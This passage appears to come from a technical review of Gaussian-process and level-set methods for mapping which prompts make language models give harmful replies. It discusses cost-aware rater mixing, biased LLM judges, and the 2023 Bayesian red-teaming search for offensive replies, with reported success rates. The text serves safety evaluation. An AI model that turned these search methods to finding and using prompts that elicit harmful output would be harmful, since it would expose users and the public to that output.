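where Cov(z, x) is the GP's current covariance between the two points. The numerator is the same for every noise level. Leaving the truncation aside, the level with the highest score at a given point is therefore the one with the lowest value of

c(v + n) = cv + cn

When v is large, the term cv dominates, so the cheapest reading is the best choice, since even a noisy reading removes most of the initial uncertainty. When v is small, cn dominates, so the best choice is the reading with the lowest product of cost and noise variance. The cost of reaching a given accuracy by repetition is proportional to this product, because halving the noise variance of an average takes twice as many readings.

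For the three levels in the synthetic test, the figures are:

| Noise variance n | Cost c | cn | c(v + n) at v = 1 | at v = 0.005 | at v = 0.0001 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 2 | 0.1 | 2.1 | 0.110 | 0.1002 |
| 0.001 | 10 | 0.01 | 10.01 | 0.060 | 0.0110 |
| 0.000001 | 15 | 0.000015 | 15.00 | 0.075 | 0.0015 |

The noisiest reading has the lowest value, and is therefore best, until v falls to about 0.011. The middle level is best from there down to about 0.002, and the cleanest reading is best below that.

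Most points never need a clean reading. If one noisy reading is near 0, the variance at that point falls from 1 to 0.048. With a multiplier of 3, the upper bound is then about 0.65, far below the threshold of 2.25, so the point leaves M at a cost of 2. Only points close to the threshold stay undecided long enough for the cost of a more precise reading to matter. If a pool contains few unsafe prompts, and the judge has noise but no bias, a few cheap ratings should likewise be enough to classify most of the pool.

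### The guarantee

TruVaR has a slightly different standard of accuracy from the 2013 algorithm. Every point labelled high or low must be labelled correctly, and every undecided point must have a true value within ε/2 of the threshold. Bogunovic and colleagues prove that TruVaR meets this standard, with probability at least 1 − δ, once it has spent a certain amount on measurements. They make the same assumptions about the kernel and the noise as the 2013 proof. They also assume that measurements have diminishing returns, meaning that a new reading reduces the variance at a point by less when other readings are already available.

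Their Corollary 3.2 covers selectable noise levels. Let T*(k) be the number of readings that their theory requires if every reading uses level k, and let c(k) be the cost of such a reading. TruVaR then reaches the standard by the time its spending equals

min over k of c(k) T*(k)

So the cost bound is as good as the best bound for any single level, and nobody has to know in advance which level that is. For a very small ε, T*(k) is roughly proportional to the noise variance divided by ε², apart from factors that grow slowly. The cost bound therefore depends mainly on the cost per measurement multiplied by the noise variance.

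The bound gets somewhat worse when the raters' costs differ widely, because β increases with the ratio of the highest cost to the lowest. For a pool of 5,694 prompts with two raters and δ = 0.05, β at the thousandth rating is about 53 if both raters cost the same and about 78 if one costs 500 times as much as the other, which raises the required spending by about half.

Corollary 3.2 compares upper bounds, which can be far from actual performance. The formula for T*(k) contains a term that becomes very large when the noise is very small. At ε = 0.1, the cost bound for the cleanest level in the synthetic test is more than 3,000 times the bound for the noisiest level, although the cleanest level did better late in that test. The corollary also doesn't guarantee any gain from mixing levels. The evidence for that gain comes from the experiment, which used a single random function.

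### Buying accuracy by repetition

A developer can also get a clean measurement by averaging noisy ones. The average of r independent readings has noise variance n/r and costs rc, so its price of precision is still cn. Taking the readings one at a time is better by TruVaR's score, because the algorithm can stop or move to another prompt after each one.

Averaging makes sense if each round has a fixed overhead. *Adaptive Batching for Gaussian Process Surrogates* (Lyu and Ludkovski, 2020) studies level set estimation for noisy simulations, where the overhead is the computing time needed to update the GP and choose the next point. One of its methods chooses the point and the number of repeats together, to maximize the expected reduction in misclassification per unit of total computing time, including overhead. The paper's methods reduced designs of about 100,000 simulations to a few hundred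 distinct points, each simulated many times.

If benefit is measured by TruVaR's variance reduction and each round has an overhead of o, the best number of repeats is √(on/(cv)), where n is the noise variance, c is the price of one reading and v is the model's current variance at the prompt. For example, if the overhead equals the price of ten readings and the noise variance is 0.5, the best number is about two at v = 1 and about 22 at v = 0.01. Lyu and Ludkovski found the same tendency for their own measure, with more repeats near the threshold and later in the search.

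The idea also works without Gaussian processes. Croci, Haji-Ali and Powell (2025), in *An Adaptive Sampling Algorithm for Level-set Approximation*, divide the domain into cells, refine only those that may contain the boundary, and take more samples per point in smaller cells. If the error of the local approximation falls with the square of the cell's width, halving the width requires 16 times as many samples per point. Their method assumes that the error of an average shrinks towards zero as the number of samples grows.

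For harm ratings, this holds only if each rating uses a new reply and the rater has no bias.

### A judge and a human as two noise levels

One could treat a judge as a noisy instrument and a human rater as a clean one in TruVaR. As an invented example, suppose that harm is scaled so that the prior variance is 1, and that a judge's rating costs $0.01 and has a noise variance of 0.5, while a human's costs $5 and has a noise variance of 0.1. Each unit of precision (the inverse of noise variance) then costs $0.005 from the judge and $0.50 from the human.

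At a single prompt, the judge's score exceeds the human's by a factor of

5(v + 0.1) / (0.01(v + 0.5)) = 500 (v + 0.1)/(v + 0.5)

This factor is about 367 at v = 1 and falls towards 100 as v shrinks. A human rating therefore reduces the variance at most five times as much as a judge's rating, but costs 500 times as much. Truncation can only reduce the human rating's advantage, because it limits how much of a large reduction counts. Since this holds at every prompt, TruVaR never buys a human rating.

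Less noisy human ratings would hardly change the outcome. At these prices, the rule would never choose a human rating unless its noise variance were below 0.001. Even if human ratings had no noise, the rule would choose one only once v had fallen to about 0.001.

In practice, a rating of a single reply is always noisy, because replies to the same prompt vary. Zhu and colleagues' estimates for Qwen 2.5 7B imply that even a perfect rater's scores would have about 15% of the judge's total noise variance. TruVaR would therefore never choose the perfect rater if each rating cost more than about seven times as much as the judge's. In Hakimi and colleagues' study, crowdworkers cost nearly eighty times as much as the model.

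If the judge's errors are independent and average to zero, the algorithm is right to choose the judge over human raters. For $5, a developer can buy either one human rating with a standard error of 0.32 or 500 judge ratings whose average has a standard error of 0.03.

Suppose the judge has a bias of b at this prompt. The mean squared error of its average after m ratings is b² + 0.5/m, and more ratings don't reduce the b² term. With $5 to spend, the human is more accurate if the bias exceeds 0.31. $50 buys either ten human ratings or 5,000 judge ratings, and the human average is more accurate if the bias exceeds 0.10. A larger budget therefore lowers the bias at which human ratings become the better choice.

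TruVaR has no term for the judge's bias and can't detect it. If a prompt's true harm is 0.1 below the threshold and the judge's bias is +0.2, the judge's average rating settles 0.1 above the threshold. With a multiplier of 3, the bounds exclude the threshold after about 450 ratings, and the prompt leaves M with the wrong label. By then the developer has spent $4.50 on the prompt, nearly the price of a human rating.

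Errors that average to zero over the whole pool can do the same damage if they aren't independent. If any two of the judge's errors on a prompt have a correlation of ρ, the variance of an average of m ratings is

0.5 (ρ + (1 − ρ)/m)

and it never falls below 0.5ρ. At ρ = 0.2, this limit is 0.1, the noise variance of one human rating. No number of judge ratings could then beat a single human. Such a correlation arises if the judge rates the same reply repeatedly, or if it consistently misreads certain prompts. Ratings of paraphrases may not help either, since the judge may misread them in the same way. The GP would count their agreement as independent confirmation.

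Engineers have met this problem in Bayesian optimization, the search for the maximum of a function that is expensive to evaluate. Zanjani Foumani, Shishehbor and colleagues (2022), in *Multi-Fidelity Cost-Aware Bayesian Optimization*, warn that a rule that divides information by cost will sample a very cheap source very often, and may converge to that source's maximum instead of the true one. They report that some users adjust the prices by hand, for instance from 1000/50/1 to 1/0.5/0.1. With the invented raters, a developer would have to enter a price below five cents for the human before TruVaR bought any human ratings. That false price would then determine how many it bought, regardless of how biased the judge is.

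Zanjani Foumani and colleagues instead use cheap sources only to explore and the accurate source only to home in on the maximum, and they exclude sources that appear severely biased. A similar approach for prompts would use the judge to find suspicious regions and human raters to label prompts near the threshold. It would still miss an unsafe region if the judge consistently scored its prompts as harmless.

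A judge with a systematic bias can still help if its scores rise and fall with those of the human raters. Chaudhuri and Willcox (2026) make this point about biased sources in general in *Enabling risk and reliability analysis in next-generation computational tools via multifidelity methods*, a review of methods that combine models of different accuracy. To use such a judge safely, an algorithm needs a model of the bias, which CLoVER provides and TruVaR lacks.

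### Costs beyond the next step

TruVaR looks only one measurement ahead. Kearns, Jedynak and Lipor (2023), in *A Finite-Horizon Approach to Active Level Set Estimation*, criticise it for ignoring how the current choice affects later costs. In their example, a drone mapping wildfire smoke may fly a long way to an informative place and end up far from everywhere else it needs to go.

Their alternative plans a fixed number of measurements in advance. The simplest version searches along a line for the one place where the function crosses the threshold. Each measurement goes some fraction of the way into the interval that still contains the crossing. The plan minimises the expected length of the final interval plus λ times the expected distance travelled. With λ = 0, this is ordinary bisection. With λ = 1, a rule that looks one step ahead always moves 25% of the way in, while by their formula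 the best 20-step plan starts at 5% and works up to 25%. The plan's expected total is about 0.55, roughly 18% lower than the one-step rule's 0.67.

To map an area, they run such searches along several parallel lines and fit a boundary through the crossings. They tested this on air quality data from the 2018 Camp Fire in California, simulating flights at two speeds and with two sampling times. Their method mislabelled about 3% of the area after 5 to 10 hours, whereas TruVaR mislabelled 14% to 15% after 13 to 25 hours. On synthetic data, TruVaR took slightly less time when travel was fast relative to sampling, but was usually less accurate.

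Planning ahead probably accounts for only part of this gap. Kearns and colleagues assume a single connected region whose boundary is a function of one coordinate, which gives their method much information that TruVaR lacks. They acknowledge that TruVaR can find several separate regions. Unsafe prompts may well form scattered clusters in an embedding with hundreds of dimensions, in which case the method of Kearns and colleagues wouldn't carry over. Travel costs also have no close parallel for prompts, since a rating usually costs the same whichever prompt came before it.

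Choosing between noise levels one step at a time can still waste money. Suppose an isolated point in the synthetic test is so close to the threshold that classifying it requires a variance of 0.001. Starting from a variance of 1, the one-step rule buys five noisy readings for a total of 10, then one reading at the middle noise level for another 10. The middle reading alone would have been enough, at half the total cost. The algorithm cannot identify such points at the start, but one or two noisy readings are enough for most points, so the waste is limited to points near the threshold. A developer with good prior information about a prompt could avoid it.

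### Cheap measurements in the wrong place

In all of these examples, a cheap measurement is taken at the right point but is imprecise. *Active learning for level set estimation under cost-dependent input uncertainty* (Inatsu, Karasuyama and colleagues, 2019) considers cheap measurements that may be taken at the wrong point. For example, a cheap X-ray machine may miss its target on a piece of material, or a biologist may replace an amino acid at random because a precise substitution costs more. The measurement can still be accurate, and the experimenter learns afterwards which point was measured.

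Something similar happens when a language model writes the test prompts. A developer might ask for a polite request about a certain kind of fraud and receive something slightly different. The developer can't control exactly which prompt gets rated, but the rating is still valid for the prompt the model wrote, and the GP can use it there. With a noisy judge, the developer chooses the prompt, but the score is uncertain.

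Repetition also helps less here, because independent noisy ratings of prompt x average out to f(x), while misdirected measurements scatter around x and may never hit it, so they give information about its neighbourhood. To choose among them, Inatsu and colleagues calculate how many points each measurement is expected to classify, average that number over the places where it might land, and divide by its cost. Their proof that the search finishes requires that some affordable option has a chance of landing near each point and that the algorithm chooses at random often enough. They left out the random choices in their synthetic experiments.

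On a function of two variables with options costing 1, 2 and 3, their method was more accurate than any single option for the same total cost. In a second experiment, they also let the algorithm choose lower output noise at a higher cost, with variances of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.1, and it again beat every fixed combination. Finally, they simulated 400 variants of a light-sensitive protein, using a fitted model in place of laboratory measurements. The method did nearly as well when it had to learn where the random mutations would land as when it was given this information beforehand. It did worse when it wrongly assumed that all outcomes were equally likely.

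A developer could face both kinds of uncertainty at once if a model writes the prompts and a judge rates the replies. Inatsu and colleagues' formula for this case adds the two costs and still assumes that the output noise has a mean of zero. A biased judge would therefore distort its results, just as it distorts TruVaR's.

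## Bayesian red teaming: the 2023 search for offensive replies

None of the algorithms described so far was built for text. *Query-Efficient Black-Box Red Teaming via Bayesian Optimization* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2023) was an early attempt to choose test prompts with a Gaussian process. Its goal was to find as many varied prompts as possible that drew an offensive reply, using a limited number of queries to the model, rather than to map the unsafe prompts. The tests covered systems of the time, such as the chatbot BlenderBot-3B, GPT-3 and the image generator Stable Diffusion. These are far behind current models, so the success rates are mostly of historical interest. The method is still relevant because it combines a score that takes few resources to obtain with one that takes more, in a way that TruVaR doesn't.

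### How the search works

The search starts from a fixed pool of prompts. Some pools come from human dialogue datasets, such as ConvAI2 with 116,000 utterances. Others contain questions generated by language models, and the largest of these has a million. The target model gives one reply to each prompt tested, and a classifier scores the reply from −1 to 1. A reply counts as offensive if it scores above the threshold h = 0. For the dialogue pools, the classifier takes the prompt and reply joined together as input.

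BlenderBot and two of the other chatbots always chose the most probable next word, so a given prompt always got the same reply. The function f was therefore the score of that one reply, and r, the chance variation in the reply, was zero. This suits the algorithm, which never tests a prompt twice. For a model that samples its replies, estimating a prompt's average score would require repeated tests.

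After 50 random prompts, the algorithm fits a GP to the scores, using a sentence embedding of each prompt as its location. It then picks new prompts by expected improvement, a rule from Bayesian optimization that Močkus proposed in 1975. Astudillo and Frazier (2022), in *Thinking inside the box*, define it as

EI(x) = E[max(f(x) − f⁺, 0)]

where f⁺ is normally the highest value found so far. If measurements have no noise, this equals Δ Φ(Δ/σ) + σ φ(Δ/σ), where Δ is the prediction minus f⁺, σ is the standard deviation, and Φ and φ are the cumulative distribution and density of the standard normal.

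To collect many offensive replies, one doesn't need each to be worse than the last. Lee and colleagues therefore capped the reference value f⁺ at the threshold. Once the search has found an offensive reply, and leaving aside the penalty described below, f⁺ is zero and EI is the expected amount by which a reply's score exceeds zero. Three invented prompts show how this differs from the straddle rule:

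| Prompt | Prediction | Standard deviation | Expected improvement | Straddle score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.60 | −0.40 |
| Q | 0.0 | 0.3 | 0.12 | 0.59 |
| R | −0.6 | 0.4 | 0.01 | 0.18 |

P is almost certainly offensive. Expected improvement ranks it first, with a score five times the next highest, while straddle ranks it last because its classification is already nearly certain.

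The rule alone would keep testing near-copies of prompt P, so Lee and colleagues subtract a penalty that grows with a prompt's similarity to the offensive prompts already found. They measure similarity with Self-BLEU, which here compares texts by the words and word pairs they share, so a paraphrase in different words largely escapes the penalty. The algorithm raises the penalty's weight by 1% whenever the prompts found are more alike than a set limit, and lowers it when they are well below the limit.

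### Keeping the GP affordable

In *A Tutorial on Bayesian Optimization*, Frazier (2018) describes the approach as best suited to fewer than 20 dimensions, typically with a few hundred evaluations. Lee and colleagues used embeddings with hundreds of dimensions and up to 20,000 queries. Because the time needed to fit a GP grows with the cube of the number of results, they fitted theirs to at most 1,000 results, which takes about 1/8,000 of the time needed to fit all 20,000.

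They chose the subset by starting from a random result and repeatedly adding the one least similar to those already in it. This gives the GP data from across the whole range of tested prompts, but it tends to discard results with close neighbours. That is a drawback for mapping, because a pair of similar prompts on opposite sides of the threshold is the best evidence of where the boundary runs.

The algorithm also tests prompts in batches of ten, so it refits the GP about 2,000 times instead of 20,000. It shortlists the 200 prompts with the highest expected improvement and starts the batch with the best one. It then repeatedly adds the shortlisted prompt whose result would be most uncertain if the results for the prompts already in the batch were known. The 2013 level set algorithm avoids clusters in its batches in a similar way. With these shortcuts, a search of ConvAI2 took three hours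 on a single graphics processor.

### What the search found

Lee and colleagues compared the search with choosing prompts at random from the same pool. They also scored the offensiveness of each prompt without a reply and tested the highest-scoring prompts. The last column below shows the search when it also used these scores as input. Each figure is the percentage of tested prompts that drew an offensive reply or image.

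| Model and pool | Queries | Random | GP search | Highest prompt scores | GP search with prompt score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BlenderBot-3B, ConvAI2 | 20,000 | 1.1 | 4.3 | 4.8 | 4.8 |
| BlenderBot-3B, Empathetic Dialogues | 20,000 | 2.8 | 7.0 | 6.5 | 7.2 |
| BlenderBot-3B, questions written by Bloom | 20,000 | 0.8 | 10.3 | 7.8 | 12.4 |
| BlenderBot-3B, questions written by OPT-66B | 20,000 | 4.2 | 11.4 | 41.5 | 52.5 |
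| BlenderBot-3B, Bot Adversarial Dialogue | 20,000 | 25.2 | 50.2 | 57.2 | 57.5 |
| GPT-3.5 "Friend chat", Bot Adversarial Dialogue | 5,000 | 10.7 | 40.4 | 40.8 | 52.5 |
| GPT-3, Real Toxicity Prompts | 10,000 | 34.1 | 50.6 | 24.0 | 59.1 |
| Stable Diffusion, prompts written by OPT-66B | 5,000 | 5.5 | 27.6 | – | – |

The GP search beat random choice in every comparison, by factors of about 1.5 to 13, which is good evidence that offensive replies cluster in the embedding space, at least for these models. But testing the most offensive-looking prompts beat the plain GP search on four of the seven text rows, one of them by a wide margin. A second version, which also edits the prompts it selects, found several times as many offensive replies on most of the dialogue pools.

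Some of the low percentages understate how well the search worked. If 1.1% of ConvAI2 prompts draw an offensive reply, the pool contains about 1,300 such prompts. The plain search found about 860 of them, or two thirds, after testing 17% of the pool. No method could have achieved a success rate above 6.4% on this pool with 20,000 queries. In the pool of a million questions generated by Bloom, the search found about a quarter of an estimated 8,000 that draw offensive replies after testing 2% of the pool.

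The search also found slightly more varied prompts than the baselines did, partly because it was designed to. In the dialogue experiments, Lee and colleagues set the limit on similarity just below the baseline's figure, and the penalty steered the search towards that limit.

### Why a collection of failures isn't a map

The search left 96,000 ConvAI2 prompts untested, and about 400 of them would probably draw offensive replies. The method returns only the prompts it tested and the subset that drew offensive replies, so the untested prompts get no labels. The GP could predict those labels, with confidence bounds to mark the undecided prompts, but Lee and colleagues used it only to choose tests and didn't report its accuracy on untested prompts.

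The predictions might also make a poor map. Expected improvement gives almost no weight to a prompt like R, which is probably safe but uncertain, although a map would need to establish whether R is safe. It scores a near-certain failure above a prompt on the boundary. After the initial 50 prompts, the search therefore tests few on the safe side, except when it wrongly predicted a failure or had no better candidates left.

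In *Bayesian Optimal Active Search and Surveying*, Garnett, Krishnamurthy and colleagues (2012) had already distinguished three goals: finding as many members of a class as possible, estimating the class's share of a population, and learning an accurate model. They point out that a search can do very well and still leave a model that is "completely inaccurate on large swathes of the domain".

A search that plans ahead explores more. In an example from the same paper, two linked points are either both targets or both not, and a third point is independent. If the linked pair has a 30% chance of being targets, the third point has a 40% chance, and two tests are allowed, a greedy search tests the third point first and finds 0.7 targets on average. Starting with a linked point raises the average to 0.88, because a success guarantees another and a failure still leaves a test for the third point.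 Garnett and colleagues prove that, in suitably constructed cases, looking further ahead can be better by any factor. With prompts, planning ahead favours testing one member of a large group of paraphrases, because the result improves the GP's predictions for the whole group even if the reply is harmless. But once a prompt and its neighbours are unlikely to be targets, even an ideal search gains nothing from a test that only confirms this.

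*Bayesian Safety Validation for Failure Probability Estimation of Black-Box Systems* (Moss, Kochenderfer and colleagues, 2023) uses a GP in a way much closer to mapping than Lee and colleagues do. The method divides its tests among three rules, which pick points where the GP's standard deviation is large, pick points near the predicted boundary of the failure region, and sample from inside that region. The first two rules initially favour conditions that are likely to occur in use, but this preference fades as tests accumulate. Moss and colleagues applied the method to a neural network that detects runways, varying only the glide slope angle and the distance to the runway, so it is unclear whether the method would work as well with hundreds of dimensions.

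### The cheap score as an input

Lee and colleagues' use of the prompt's offensiveness score is the most useful part of their work for someone who wants to mix raters. The score takes little compute because it needs no reply from the model. On four dialogue pools, its correlation with the joint score of prompt and reply ranged from 0.24 to 0.46, so a linear prediction from it would explain only 6% to 21% of the variance in the joint score.

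They appended this score to the embedding as one more coordinate, rather than entering it in the GP as a measurement of f. Two prompts therefore count as closer if their scores are similar. The GP learns from the tested prompts how much the coordinate matters, and in which direction.

Adding the cheap score as a coordinate protects the GP against several kinds of error in that score. If the score is 0.1 too high for every prompt, nothing changes, because the kernel depends only on differences between inputs. If the score is useless, fitting can increase that coordinate's length scale until the kernel practically ignores it. Even a score that is negatively correlated with offensive replies can help. On Real Toxicity Prompts, testing the highest-scoring prompts did worse than random choice (24.0% against 34.1%), yet adding the score as a coordinate raised the GP search's result from 50.6% to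 59.1%.

Having many cheap scores also can't create false confidence, because each score is used as a coordinate and narrows the bounds only once there are test results at prompts with similar scores and embeddings. If the score were entered as a rating instead, with a prior variance of 0.04 and an error variance of 0.01, the standard deviation at every prompt would fall from 0.20 to 0.09 or less before the model had produced a single reply.

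The drawback of this caution is that the cheap score provides no information about harm on its own. With a constant prior mean, the GP makes the same prediction for every prompt until the first test results come in. It can correct a misleading score only where it has relevant results. If the score is too low for polite requests about fraud, for example, the GP can correct it only after such requests are tested, and a search for likely failures may never test them. Every prompt gets the cheap score, and every tested prompt also gets the score the GP predicts, so the method doesn't decide which rater to use.

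One could use the same design with a judge and human raters by making the judge's score a coordinate and entering only the human ratings as measurements. Hakimi and colleagues paid a tenth of a cent per rating, and at that price having a judge rate one reply to each of 5,694 prompts would cost about $6. The model would first have to reply to every prompt, and because its replies to the same prompt can vary, it would be better to average the judge's scores over several replies. Lee and colleagues didn't try this. They suggest replacing the classifier with human raters, or combining human scores with the classifier's, and leave both to future work.

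The 2023 Bayesian red teaming experiments treated the classifier's scores as the truth, and giving the GP a cheap score as an extra input cannot correct errors in the scores it is trained to predict. In the dialogue pools, the same classifier supplied both scores, and the text it scored included the prompt each time. If the classifier overreacts to a certain word in prompts, both scores rise together, and the GP learns to rely on the cheap score. People who checked a sample of results from the version that edits prompts confirmed 131 of the 224 that the classifier had flagged.

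### AutoODD: one GP per category

*AutoODD* (Martin, Patrikar and Scherer, 2025) replaces the pool of sentences with descriptions built from keywords. Its goal is to find a vision model's operational design domain, the conditions in which the model works reliably. A person lists categories, such as season and weather, with a few keywords for each. A language model picks one keyword per category, a generator turns the description into an image or a video, and the vision model passes or fails the resulting test. A separate GP for each category learns which keywords go with failure. In some runs, the GPs override the language model's choice in a tenth of the steps.

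The first test used images of handwritten digits in ten colours, for 100 combinations. Martin and colleagues trained a small classifier without the digit 7, without the colour cyan, or without ten random pairs of digit and colour. AutoODD found the failures much faster when a whole digit or colour was missing than when the gaps were random. The separate GPs are probably part of the reason. If the ten missing pairs are scattered, each digit and each colour fails about once in ten, so neither the digit nor the colour alone identifies the failing pairs. Harmful replies may often depend on combinations too, such as a topic that is dangerous only in a certain kind of request.

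The second test was AirTrack, a system that detects other aircraft in flight, with five categories and 1,440 combinations. The GPs' overrides found failures faster than random overrides did, whereas on the digits the two did about equally well. Without overrides, AutoODD found far fewer failures. Letting the language model decide when to query the GPs also worked worse than fixed overrides, partly because it sometimes repeated a test. Martin and colleagues present these results mainly as curves, and they describe the overrides inconsistently, in one place as choosing the most likely failure and in another as choosing the most uncertain input. That makes it hard to tell how much of the gain came from exploration.

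They also claim that the overrides guarantee that the search covers the whole menu. This would be true if the search continued until it had tried every combination, but the language model can stop it earlier.

A menu makes the results easy to read, since "fails in fog" means more to a developer than a region of an embedding. For prompts, the categories might be topic, language and tone, but the map would then cover only the keywords that someone had thought to list. AutoODD also doesn't label untested combinations. In the digit test, the language model is instructed to check every suspected failure, even if a whole row of the grid seems to fail. That is practical with 100 combinations, but with a large pool of prompts it would give up the main saving of level set estimation.

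## ProEval: a pre-trained Gaussian process for finding failures

Lee and colleagues' search started from scratch with each model, so its first 50 queries went to random prompts. In ProEval, a Google DeepMind framework from April 2026, Huang and colleagues use data on where other models failed to set the GP's prior mean and kernel before the target model has answered anything. They also describe the search for failures as level set estimation, which brings ProEval closer to mapping failures than Bayesian red teaming was. Each score is 1 if the model fails on a prompt and 0 if it succeeds.

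### A prior from other models' scores

If other models have already answered the same prompts, the GP doesn't need an embedding. Let yᵢⱼ be the score of model i on prompt j, and let ûⱼ be the average score on prompt j over N models. The prior mean for prompt j is ûⱼ, and the kernel is the sample covariance

k(xⱼ, xₖ) = Σᵢ (yᵢⱼ − ûⱼ)(yᵢₖ − ûₖ) / (N − 1)

Two prompts are therefore similar if the same models fail on both, even if they have no words in common. In this invented example, five models have answered four prompts, the error variance is 0.1, and the target model has just failed on prompt A:

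| Prompt | Scores of the five models | Prior mean | Covariance with A | New prediction for the target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1, 1, 0, 0, 0 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.85 |
| B | 1, 1, 1, 0, 0 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.90 |
| C | 0, 0, 1, 1, 0 | 0.4 | −0.2 | 0.10 |
| D | 0, 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The prediction for C falls because the models that failed on A succeeded on C. A Matérn kernel on embeddings can't produce this drop, since its covariances are always positive.

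No model failed on D, so its prior mean and variance are both zero. The GP therefore predicts with no uncertainty that the target will succeed on D, and even observing a failure there would not change the prediction. This is a serious gap for safety because, in the seven-model comparison described earlier, nearly a third of the prompts that drew any harmful reply drew one from only one model. For each of those prompts, a prior built from the other six models would rule out the one model's failure. Adding a small independent variance to every prompt would let a direct test correct the prediction, but the GP would still predict success until someone ran that test.

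Huang and colleagues prove that, if the scores of all the models come from one shared GP, this prior gives unbiased estimates of a model's average score. They also bound the error, but the proof assumes many more earlier models than tests of the target. They note that the bound is informative only if the number of models outgrows the number of prompts. Their experiments had at most 15 earlier models and between 700 and 2,000 prompts per benchmark. The theorem covers only the average score, not whether individual prompts are labeled correctly.

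For prompts that no model has answered, ProEval falls back on embeddings. The raw version applies a Matérn kernel to embeddings from a fixed OpenAI model. The tuned version adds a small neural network, trained on other models' results, so that distances between prompts better reflect differences in score.

### Searching inside the probable failure set

ProEval's probable failure set contains every prompt for which

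μ(x) + βσ(x) ≥ h

Within this set, the search tests the prompt with the largest variance σ²(x). With β = 0, the set contains the prompts that have at least an even chance of exceeding the threshold. With a larger β, the set also includes prompts that probably don't exceed it but might.

The ambiguity score, by contrast, is used to find the boundary. The table below lists the invented prompts P, Q and R from the discussion of Bayesian red teaming, where h = 0, and a fourth, T. The last two columns show ProEval's score for two values of β.

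| Prompt | Prediction | Standard deviation | Straddle score | ProEval, β = 0 | ProEval, β = 1.96 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 0.6 | 0.10 | −0.40 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Q | 0.0 | 0.30 | 0.59 | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| R | −0.6 | 0.40 | 0.18 | excluded | 0.16 |
| T | 0.8 | 0.35 | −0.11 | 0.12 | 0.12 |

Straddle picks Q, whose prediction lies on the threshold. With β = 0, ProEval picks T, which is about 99% likely to be a failure. With a multiplier of 1.96, the 2013 algorithm would already have labelled T unsafe and would never test it. T is a good choice for someone collecting failures because it is probably one, and its large variance suggests that it isn't a near-copy of a prompt already tested.

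With β = 1.96, ProEval picks R, so a larger β makes the search more like mapping. The set then includes every prompt except those confidently classified as safe. ProEval still tests prompts confidently classified as unsafe, such as T. Removing those too would leave only the undecided prompts, and ProEval would then apply the largest-deviation rule to them.

### Failures on reasoning questions

Huang and colleagues tested the search on two reasoning benchmarks: StrategyQA, which contains yes-or-no questions that require several unstated steps, and GSM8K, which contains school mathematics problems. Each run used 100 tests of Gemini 2.5 Flash at temperature 0. With raw embeddings, ProEval found failures in 48.0% of its tests on StrategyQA and 30.0% on GSM8K, compared with 17.3% and 7.0% for random choice. It found its first failure on the third test for StrategyQA and the fourth for GSM8K, while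 random choice took about nine and twelve tests. The tuned embeddings did slightly worse, at 46.0% and 28.0%.

A failure in these results was a wrong answer to a question with a known answer, not an unsafe response, so there was no rater whose judgments could be noisy or biased. Huang and colleagues counted the failures and measured how varied they were, but didn't report how accurately the GP labelled the untested prompts. The results are good evidence that failures cluster in the embedding space, but weaker evidence that the GP could locate the boundary of each cluster.

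ProEval can also write new questions, which would help if the pool lacked some kind of attack. A language model, Gemini 3 Pro in the main experiments, receives several questions that the GP predicts the target will fail and writes a new one that follows the same pattern. On mathematics, 27.7% of these questions produced a failure, compared with 7.3% when Gemini 3 Pro wrote questions without guidance. With random example questions, the rate was 6.3%, so the GP's choice of examples mattered. The gain on StrategyQA was smaller, from 30.3% without guidance to 40.3%. A variant that also assigns each question a topic reached 26.0% there, below the rate without guidance.

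Gemini 3 Pro also supplied the answer key, which made it a kind of judge. Huang and colleagues solved 80 of the questions themselves and found that the key was wrong on eight. On five of those eight, Gemini 2.5 Flash had made the same mistake, so its answer was scored as a success. On two others, Flash's answer was wrong in a different way, and on the last its answer was right but its reasoning was flawed. Huang and colleagues conclude that the reported failure rates are lower bounds. Eight questions are weak evidence for that, and faulty questions could inflate the rates. One of their example failures is on a question about how many jelly beans go in each bowl when 85 are split equally between two, which has no whole-number answer. Still, the five shared mistakes illustrate a danger for any map that relies on an LLM judge, because a judge that makes the same mistakes as the target will miss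 the target's failures.

### Do similar prompts get similar scores?

*ProEval* also covers four safety datasets, but only to estimate averages. In these tests, the models rated comments, conversations or images, and the score was 1 if a model's label differed from the human one. The function f was therefore a judge's error rather than the harm in a model's replies. The results are still useful, because if a judge's errors vary smoothly over an embedding, a GP could learn the judge's bias from a limited number of paired ratings.

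ProEval estimates an average by taking the mean of the GP's predictions over the whole pool. It tests the items that most reduce the uncertainty of that mean. The table shows the errors for DICES, a dataset of conversations with safety ratings from many people. The last column averages the errors over all 16 models that Huang and colleagues tested.

| Method | Gemini 2.5 Flash, chosen items | Gemini 2.5 Flash, random items | All 16 models, chosen items |
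|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average of random items | – | 0.100 | 0.111 |
| GP with raw embeddings | 0.178 | 0.105 | 0.057 |
| GP with tuned embeddings | 0.253 | 0.078 | 0.105 |
| GP with other models' scores | 0.067 | 0.064 | 0.071 |

For Gemini 2.5 Flash, the GP appears to do worse than random sampling when it uses embeddings, and better when it uses a prior from other models' scores. This is weak evidence that similar conversations don't get similar scores, because the budget was 1% of 1,500 items, or only 15. With 15 yes-or-no scores and a true rate near one half, a plain average typically misses by about 0.10 by chance. When the GP used random items instead of choosing them, its errors with embeddings were close to 0.10 or lower.

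Raw embeddings did better on the other 15 models, where they beat random sampling for 11 and had the lowest average error of the four methods. This evidence is also weaker than it seems, because the rule for choosing items ignores the scores. With the same kernel, it chooses the same 15 items for every model, so a lucky set would help all of them. It is also unclear how much the embeddings contributed, because Huang and colleagues describe the prior mean for these estimates as the average score of similar models in one place and as neutral in another.

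DICES may be a poor test of smoothness for another reason. The version they used has 350 conversations and 123 raters, and they give its full size as about 42,000 items, so an item is probably one person's rating of one conversation. If so, items with the same text can have different human labels, and no embedding of the text could tell them apart.

The best evidence on harmful replies still comes from Broadwater and Broadwater, who found that prompts close to known failures were more likely to fail later. Their classifier's training data included no other prompt with the same intent as the one it was ranking, so its success can't come merely from recognising rewordings of failed requests. But for Qwen, three quarters of the hidden failures (prompts that failed only after looking safe in the first five replies) lay outside the top tenth of the classifier's ranking. Closeness to known failures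 can therefore guide the search, but a prompt can't be declared safe just because its neighbours are.

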